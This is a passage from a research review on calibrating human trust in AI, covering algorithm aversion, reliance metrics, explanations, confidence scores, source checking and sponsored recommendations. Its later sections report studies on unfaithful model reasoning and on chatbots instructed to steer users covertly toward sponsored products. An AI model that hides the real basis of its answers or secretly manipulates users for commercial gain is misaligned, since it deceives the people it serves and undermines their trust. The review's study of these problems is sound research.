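In these examples, calibrating trust and maximising it lead to different choices under three conditions: the AI is better at some tasks than others, errors have serious consequences, and checking is a small burden compared with the errors it catches. The goals also diverge when errors stay hidden and when the developer earns money from use.

Generative AI is often unevenly reliable. It can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 American adults respond to this unevenness. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

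The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That value fell by 20 cents but the bids fell by only 6, which looks like poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Cautious people also bid less than a gamble is worth on average. Whether the failures came on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an uneven tool if they can predict where it will fail.

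People can't learn where a system fails if its errors stay hidden. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to tell helpful assistants from misleading ones only when they found out the correct answers. On the Royal Majesty, the error went unnoticed for a day before the ship ran aground. A general warning does not solve this problem, because it does not identify which answers are wrong. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Google argued in a German lawsuit over its AI-generated search overviews that users already knew not to trust such information blindly. The court rejected this defence because nothing had indicated to readers that the content was unreliable.

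The two goals can also differ in how much the developer earns. Suppose the developer in the worked example earns one cent for every answer the user relies on. It earns 100 cents if the user always relies on the AI and 60 if the user relies on it only for routine questions, so the policy that gives the user eight more right answers reduces the developer's income by 40%. If the AI were right 95% of the time on all questions, the developer would earn 100 cents under either goal, so improving the AI on hard questions would remove the conflict. Whether a developer may push users to rely on the AI for more than the 60 routine questions in the meantime is a separate, ethical question.

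Users who catch an AI making mistakes may abandon it, which gives developers some commercial reason to discourage over-reliance. But this reason is weak when users don't notice the errors, which is also when they most need protection.

### When people trust too little

Raising trust is right when people trust a system less than it deserves for the task and would gain by relying on it more, given the stakes and the effort of checking its answers. The user who never relies on the AI would get 15 more answers right by trusting it on routine questions.

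*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the best-known evidence that people reject better advice. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or those of a statistical model would determine their bonus. Across the three studies that used this task, human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's.

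Before choosing, each participant saw the model's results on 15 applicants, their own results, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

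Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another person, and in a task about airline traffic where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But in the smaller of the two airline studies, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform the human.

Participants who had not seen the model perform were rightly more confident in it than in themselves. Accurate evidence about its performance led many participants to make a worse choice, and seeing the human's record alongside the model's did not prevent this. So giving people a system's true record does not guarantee that they will rely on it appropriately.

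Giving people some control may help more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, these changes may reduce accuracy, but probably by less than abandoning the algorithm would.

These were simple statistical models, and people do not always underrate AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, summarises research showing that people abandon algorithms after minor mistakes but also give too much weight to algorithms that seem accurate. Aversion to algorithms is weaker when people see a task as objective. A developer who wants to raise trust in a product therefore needs evidence that the product's users trust it too little for the tasks in question.

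When people underuse a system, the system may need fixing more than their attitude does. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 5% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours it will give 10 real warnings and about 500 false ones, so only 2% of its warnings are real. Operators who come to doubt this alarm are right to do so. Persuading them to believe it would make their trust less calibrated, while a better alarm would deserve more trust. If the fault is dangerous enough, they should still check every warning, because even a 2% chance of a disaster can justify the effort.

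Some disuse has little to do with trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists another cause: operators may not recognise that they can choose between an automated and a manual method. These operators need someone to tell them the automated option exists.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

How often people accept an AI's advice does not show whether they should have accepted it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this more directly. The traditional method counts over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. One weakness is that it records over-reliance even when the person and the AI made the same mistake independently.

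Newer studies therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. This allows researchers to calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. As *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines it, it is the proportion of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
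- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the proportion of these cases in which the person keeps the original answer.

These ratios still depend on how each decision turned out, and a sensible policy can turn out badly in a particular case. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 95% of the time will accept five wrong answers in 100. All five count as over-reliance, even if that person had no better policy available.

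Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the traditional method of measuring reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which that method labels as relying too much.

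Guo and colleagues solve this problem by judging the person's policy. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the best expected result. People over-rely above this level and under-rely below it.

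The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. In the worked example it is 77. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, which is 85 if the available information shows only whether a question is routine or hard. The difference of 8 is the most anyone can gain by choosing between the AI and the human case by case.

A person's shortfall from the benchmark has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. To find it, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the person's actual level of reliance and subtract it from the benchmark. Discrimination loss is the rest, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

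If the user and the AI in the worked example make errors independently, they will disagree on about 39 of the 100 questions, 19 routine and 20 hard. The ideal policy follows the AI on the 19 and overrules it on the 20, which gives a reliance level of 49%. The table compares this policy with three others and measures the losses in right answers. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the possible gain, here 8, so that they can compare experiments.)

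| When the AI disagrees, the user | Level of reliance | Right answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0% | 70 | 0% | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 77 | 100% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| Follows it on routine questions only | 49% | 85 | 74% | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it 49% of the time, at random | 49% | 73 | 49% | 51% | 0 | 12 |

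The user in the last row relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but gets fewer right answers than someone who follows it blindly. Neither raising nor lowering this user's overall trust would bring the score close to 85. The user needs to learn which questions the AI handles well. The third row shows that even the best available policy does not score 100% on the two ratios, because the AI is occasionally wrong on routine questions and sometimes right on hard ones.

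Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, participants answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They relied on it too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

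In the third experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that always following it would have beaten their actual decisions, whatever form its help took. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human's opinion, so maximising reliance would have been close to the best policy.

The method treats every decision as a choice between two answers, but someone who thinks a house is worth £300,000 and hears £400,000 from an AI may settle on £350,000. It also draws on narrow evidence. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI.

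### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied calibrated trust to many decisions where nobody knows it. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because, as it correctly says, that path is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI's measurement, but that does not settle whether taking the path was a good decision.

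On their account, calibration makes sense for "small-world" problems, where people know the options and the possible outcomes. It requires a known right answer, a fixed standard and a fixed decision problem. "Large-world" problems can lack all of these. The AI may change what the user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice. The hiker might also have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, but a study that records only whether people accept the AI's recommendation would leave these options out.

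*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose a pension portfolio with advice from one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. The models gave materially different advice from identical information, and a substantial part of the difference carried over into participants' choices. The advice changed how much risk participants took and what kind, without detectably improving their returns for that risk. It is hard to say whether they relied on the AI too much, because that depends partly on how much risk each of them should have taken, and therefore on their preferences, which the advice may have influenced.

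Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal theory, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. They answer, correctly, that this theory works only once the decision problem is settled, because it assumes known payoffs and an ideal benchmark. The worked example has a benchmark of 85 only because it stipulates which answers are right. The checking threshold has a similar limit, since it requires estimates of p and L.

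However, large-world decisions usually contain smaller questions that do have answers. Nobody can know today which pension portfolio will turn out best, but anyone can check whether an AI has misstated a fund's fees, so a saver's trust in the AI on that point can be well or badly calibrated. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They want AI to do more to help people work out their goals and options, and researchers to judge decisions by the quality of this process. They admit that judging decisions this way is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

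Their objection also doesn't support maximising trust, because a developer who cannot say what a good answer would look like has even less reason to ask people to rely on its system without checking its answers.

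## Does showing users how a system works, or how sure it is, calibrate their trust?

If a user does best by following an AI on routine questions and overruling it on hard ones, they need a way to tell the two apart. Developers try to provide one through transparency, by showing how a system works, how sure it is of an answer, where it tends to fail or which sources support its answers. This information can calibrate trust only if users see it and interpret it correctly.

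Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, break this process into steps. Their trustworthiness assessment model borrows from research on how people judge one another. Nobody can see directly whether a stranger is extraverted, so people infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and constant talk. Users likewise infer a system's trustworthiness from cues, which may include an accuracy figure, an explanation or a company logo. Their impression will be accurate only if four conditions hold:

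- **Relevance.** The cue must go with how trustworthy the system really is. A record of performance on the task does, but a human-like manner may not, since a developer can give one to any system.
- **Availability.** The user must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the training data matters, but users seldom have access to it.
- **Detection.** The user must notice the cue. People easily miss information behind a faint hyperlink.
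- **Utilisation.** The user must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people tend to give a few personal experiences more weight than the results of large-scale tests.

A warning helps only the users who notice it and read it correctly. If 60% of users notice a relevant warning and half of those misread it, the warning helps only 30% of users.

The model also shows why one published accuracy figure cannot calibrate everyone's trust. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a program classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both want at least 90% accuracy, the program is good enough only for the light-skinned patient. An average across all patients would mislead one of them.

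### Explanations

Early experiments found that explanations often don't help users notice when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that giving people more information about how a model works made them worse at catching its mistakes. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) note in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that information overload may be the reason. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make wrong advice look reliable. An incoherent explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice.

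Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This reduced over-reliance, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that such methods require effort from users. Effort also affects how useful an explanation is. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, which makes sense if reading one is easier than solving the problem unaided.

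More recent work tests the explanations that language models write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked participants eight yes-or-no factual questions and showed them answers from an invented assistant. The researchers generated the answers with ChatGPT-4o and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which summarises the results, explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, which raises average trust without helping people tell them apart.

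The content of an explanation may hardly affect how much people trust it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper critical of the field, cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, this trust is unwarranted.

A biased AI can mislead experts as well. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure with an AI's help. When the AI was biased, its advice and explanations together lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

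*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) reports better results from a trivia tournament. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,440 decisions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. They abandoned a correct answer for an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one.

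Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an agent was right, but players were drawn to surface features such as quotations. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that was both among the best signs of a correct answer and among those players responded to most. These are correlations, and easy questions may produce both better explanations and more correct answers.

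### Stated reasons and actual reasons

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system arrived at its answer. A language model's explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, because the model writes them as it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely to follow, and a likely justification need not match the computation behind the answer. The reasoning steps a model displays before answering have the same weakness. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that such reasoning often fails to capture what determined the answer.

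One way to detect an unfaithful explanation is to change something in the prompt that should not affect the answer. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the user hints at B. If the displayed reasoning supports B without mentioning the hint, it leaves out what changed the answer. A user who sees only the second response can't detect this omission, however carefully they read it.

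Older methods, which highlight the parts of the input that influenced a prediction, can mislead users even when they describe the model accurately. Models sometimes use "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link with the outcome but help to correct other inputs. For instance, a program that predicts whether a patient has a disease might use room temperature to correct a cheap thermometer's reading. Highlighting room temperature would be accurate, but a doctor might conclude that warm rooms cause the disease.

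Afroogh and colleagues argue that a faithful account of a complex model is too intricate for users to follow, while a simple one leaves things out or invents them. This is a serious problem for users who want to predict how a model will behave, but it matters less to those who only want to know whether one answer is right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation for why Brazil does not hold two-thirds of South America's people was that it has about 213 million out of 440 million. Anyone can look up those figures and do the division, whether or not the model did. An unfaithful explanation can therefore support a single answer, but not what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which requires users to understand how the system really reasons.

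### Calibrated scores and calibrated users

A model's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right, and likewise for other scores, whether or not anyone looks at them. Calibrated trust also depends on what the user expects. Someone who ignores an accurate score of 80% may still expect every answer to be right. But a user who has learned that a system's "95%" answers are right 70% of the time can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model.

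People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users in the United States. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Even a perfectly calibrated score could make this user less careful than she should be.

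People tend to follow confidence scores when they have no other guide. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that participants trusted an AI's recommendations more when its confidence was above 80% and were sceptical when it was below 60%. Following the scores helps only if they are informative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they aren't, by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

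Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label calibrated if it marks a right answer as high confidence or a wrong answer as low confidence, and miscalibrated if it does the reverse. The labels were calibrated for eight puzzles, miscalibrated for seven and medium for the other five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

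The reported ratios can be converted into approximate rates. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer about one time in eight if the label was low and about one time in three if it was high. When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, they stayed wrong about six times in seven if the label was low and about one time in three if it was high.

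Across all 20 puzzles, the high and low confidence labels were right in only 8 of 15 cases, little better than chance. Participants would have done best to ignore the labels almost entirely, but nobody told them this. They also rated confident advice as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who judged a product by such ratings would have a reason to make its advice sound more confident.

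The two sets of labels went with different puzzles, and all participants saw them in the same order, so the gap between 20 points and 2 doesn't show how much a real product would gain from better scores. Accurate confidence is also not always best for decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made users more accurate, because people have trouble interpreting probabilities.

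### One score or many

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, and a single score doesn't show which are which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and gave them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on words the model had been less sure of. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

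| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% overall, and by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. No display significantly improved participants' accuracy, perhaps partly because of flaws in the scores. The step and whole-answer scores came from asking the model to rate itself, and such ratings are often too high. The shading reflected how likely the model had been to choose each word, which may be low simply because another word would express the same fact, as with "big" and "large".

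Scores for each step had the unwanted effect of making participants check the AI's answers less. Those who saw the scores clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have relied on the scores instead. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the four groups, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected these changes in behaviour.

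It would also be unusual to rely on an AI that is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right on 95% of such questions, they would answer about 86 in 100 correctly with the shading, 81 with no uncertainty information and 75 with a single score. The shading would do best because it made people agree with the AI more, not because it helped them find its errors. People might well behave differently with a more reliable AI, but the calculation shows that how well a display performs can depend heavily on the error rate researchers choose.

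Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to one question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label or percentage, with source icons, with sources and a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or with no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

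Confidence scores from different systems are also hard to compare. In one round of the trivia tournament, teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. When players and agents disagreed, confidence barely helped teams pick the right answer. Decisions based on it were right 52% of the time, compared with 92% for decisions based on the players' own knowledge.

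### Verbal uncertainty and stated limitations

When a system expresses its confidence in words rather than percentages, small differences in phrasing change the effect. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. People also differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

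*PaperTrail* compares interventions and suggests that a simple warning, such as a disclaimer that stays on the screen, can be effective. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. These findings conflict with Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, in which shading made people agree more. Perhaps readers sometimes take the unshaded words as safe, but neither result tests this.

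Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance had an unexpected effect in a British experiment. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Participants never learned the true diagnoses.

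Before participants began, one group received basic information with no examples. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The fifth group trusted individual predictions about six points more, on a 100-point scale, than the group that saw no examples. The two groups' ratings of the system as a whole did not differ once the researchers adjusted for background factors such as a general readiness to trust AI.

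Trust may have increased because admitting the weakness made the developers seem honest. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took a low-confidence label as a sign that the developers were trying to be honest. But the group told about the weakness had also seen examples, so the warning may not be the whole cause. The group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

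The two groups differed in calibration, or how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, on only three of the six performance measures the researchers tried. Which 15 cases a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information.

That result is partly an artifact of their measure. If participants had rated every prediction at 70, without noticing how accurate the AI was, their trust would still have matched a set of cases where it was right 70% of the time and missed a set where it was right 50% of the time. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. There was also no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is understandable because participants couldn't find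 out which predictions were wrong.

### Sources and verification tools

Sources let users check an answer against something outside the system. *PaperTrail* reports that in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong and supported appropriate reliance when it was right, an effect that explanations lacked.

A smaller study by Kim and colleagues suggests how this happens. Sixteen people answered factual questions with ChatGPT-4o, first in their own way and then with suggested follow-up prompts. On their first attempts, participants accepted ChatGPT's answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right, but also in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Across both attempts, they overcame a wrong answer 11 times, and had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number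 doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer discovered the error by checking a source. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

Sources can also raise trust when users don't open them. Users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). In the trustworthiness assessment model's terms, a link alone is a weak cue, because a language model can produce one for any claim. The content of the linked source is a better cue, but users have to read it to benefit.

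It is uncertain how many people verify AI answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified its answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Searching online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods, and asking the AI for its confidence was among the least common. These habits are self-reported, and Warren and colleagues note that in experiments people often leave source links unopened, although they look at evidence more when it appears within the answer, for instance in a drop-down box. Their interviewees preferred short excerpts because these showed which passage supported a claim.

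Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested a dedicated checking tool in an experiment that McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 participants they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and people found the more conversational version more credible even though its claims were just as false.

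The researchers also varied the help that participants received. Some saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had no help. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

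People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, which could explain some of this difference. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry does not report its results separately. Because every answer was false, a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked equally good, and the experiment cannot show whether checking would restore confidence in a true answer.

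### When transparency helped

Transparency helped most when it exposed specific errors. In the study with ChatGPT-4o, one participant saw the model give 2008 and later 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, then asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. In the trivia tournament, teams switched to the agents' answer 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct one, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed and one was right. When the agents disagreed, players could see that at least one was wrong, which a single confident answer would not have shown them.

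Agreement can hide errors in the same way. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Players improved as the tournament went on and they saw which agents scored. When agents disagreed, teams went from picking the right one 27% of the time to 75%. The melanoma experiment gave participants plenty of information about each prediction but no results to learn from, and their trust did not become better calibrated.

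Checking also has to be quick. The traveller who asks an AI about opening hours loses an average of one minute per answer by relying on it without checking, so a two-minute check isn't worth making. If the AI quotes the restaurant's own page beside its answer and the check takes 30 seconds, checking every time saves an average of half a minute per answer. The quotation makes it worthwhile to check for mistakes, although it doesn't change the AI's accuracy or how much the traveller trusts it.

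Finally, users need enough knowledge to judge what they find. One participant in the medical experiment reported carefully checking answers through web searches and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right. The trivia players did much better when they drew on their own expertise. But expertise in the subject is not always enough. The clinicians with the biased AI knew medicine and still missed the bias, because they also needed to know how the system tended to fail, which its explanations did not reveal.

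Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on calibrating trust in automated systems, published up to 2023, and found no field studies among them. In several of the newer experiments, the AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw many more errors than most people do in daily use. Suppose a warning makes people reject ten percentage points more of an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right half the time, the warning prevents as many errors as it causes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the warning prevents 0.5 errors per 100 questions on average and causes 9.5.

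## Does it help to tell users whose interests a system serves?

Manzini and colleagues imagine a holiday-booking assistant that favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Such an assistant can quote every price correctly and still steer its user towards someone else's goals. A confidence score cannot reveal this bias, which lies in which hotels the assistant mentions, because the score applies to individual statements, such as "this hotel is ten minutes from the beach", that may well be true.

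Suppose the assistant ranks hotels by V + wC, where V is what a hotel is worth to the user beyond its price, C is the commission it pays the developer, and w is the weight the developer gives to commission. Hotel A is worth £60 to the user and pays no commission. Hotel B is worth £45 and pays £40. If w is zero, the assistant picks A. If w is 0.5, B scores 65 against A's 60, so the assistant picks B and the user loses £15. With these commissions, the user can never lose more than £20 (0.5 × £40), and so gets a decent room and has no reason to complain.

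A notice that the developer earns commission would alert the user to the problem, but without knowing w or C, the user could not tell whether the advice was off by £1 or £20.

A mild hint about a sponsor can be enough to make language models steer people like this. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which most of the leading models, given such a hint, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In the paper's own trials, asking for a neutral comparison table first cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-source models, and from 53% to zero across two older OpenAI models. The table presumably works because it puts hotel A back on the screen. But users will ask for one only if they know it helps, and a developer might be able to train a model to slant the table too.

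### Conflicts of interest among human advisers

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy with jars of coins. Some participants saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating its value accurately. Others examined the jar up close and advised them. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones, and told some of the estimators about the conflict. These are the approximate averages:

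| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, conflict hidden | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, conflict disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $3 more than those who didn't. But their advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates were higher than when the conflict was hidden. Estimators earned the least when they knew about the conflict, and advisers earned the most. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to do so once they had warned the estimators.

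Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow an adviser's advice, even though they trust the adviser less. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who could turn down conflicts did so more often if they would have to disclose them.

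Chatbot users probably feel less of this social pressure, since they usually decide alone and have nobody to offend. The exaggeration is a greater worry, because if labels reduced sales, a developer who tuned a chatbot to maximise sales would in effect make it push harder until sales recovered.

### Labels on sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested labels with 2,012 regular readers of e-books, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

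| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

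The warning and labels together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to a drop of about 12 points. Most people who knew the chatbot would promote some books still chose one of them. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but about a third less effective.

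The steering did participants little visible harm. When offered a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. This fits the hotel example, in which the sponsored option is nearly as good as the best one. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, which suggests that many of them had not taken them in.

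People also miss labelled advertising in a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which about half the participants noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them.

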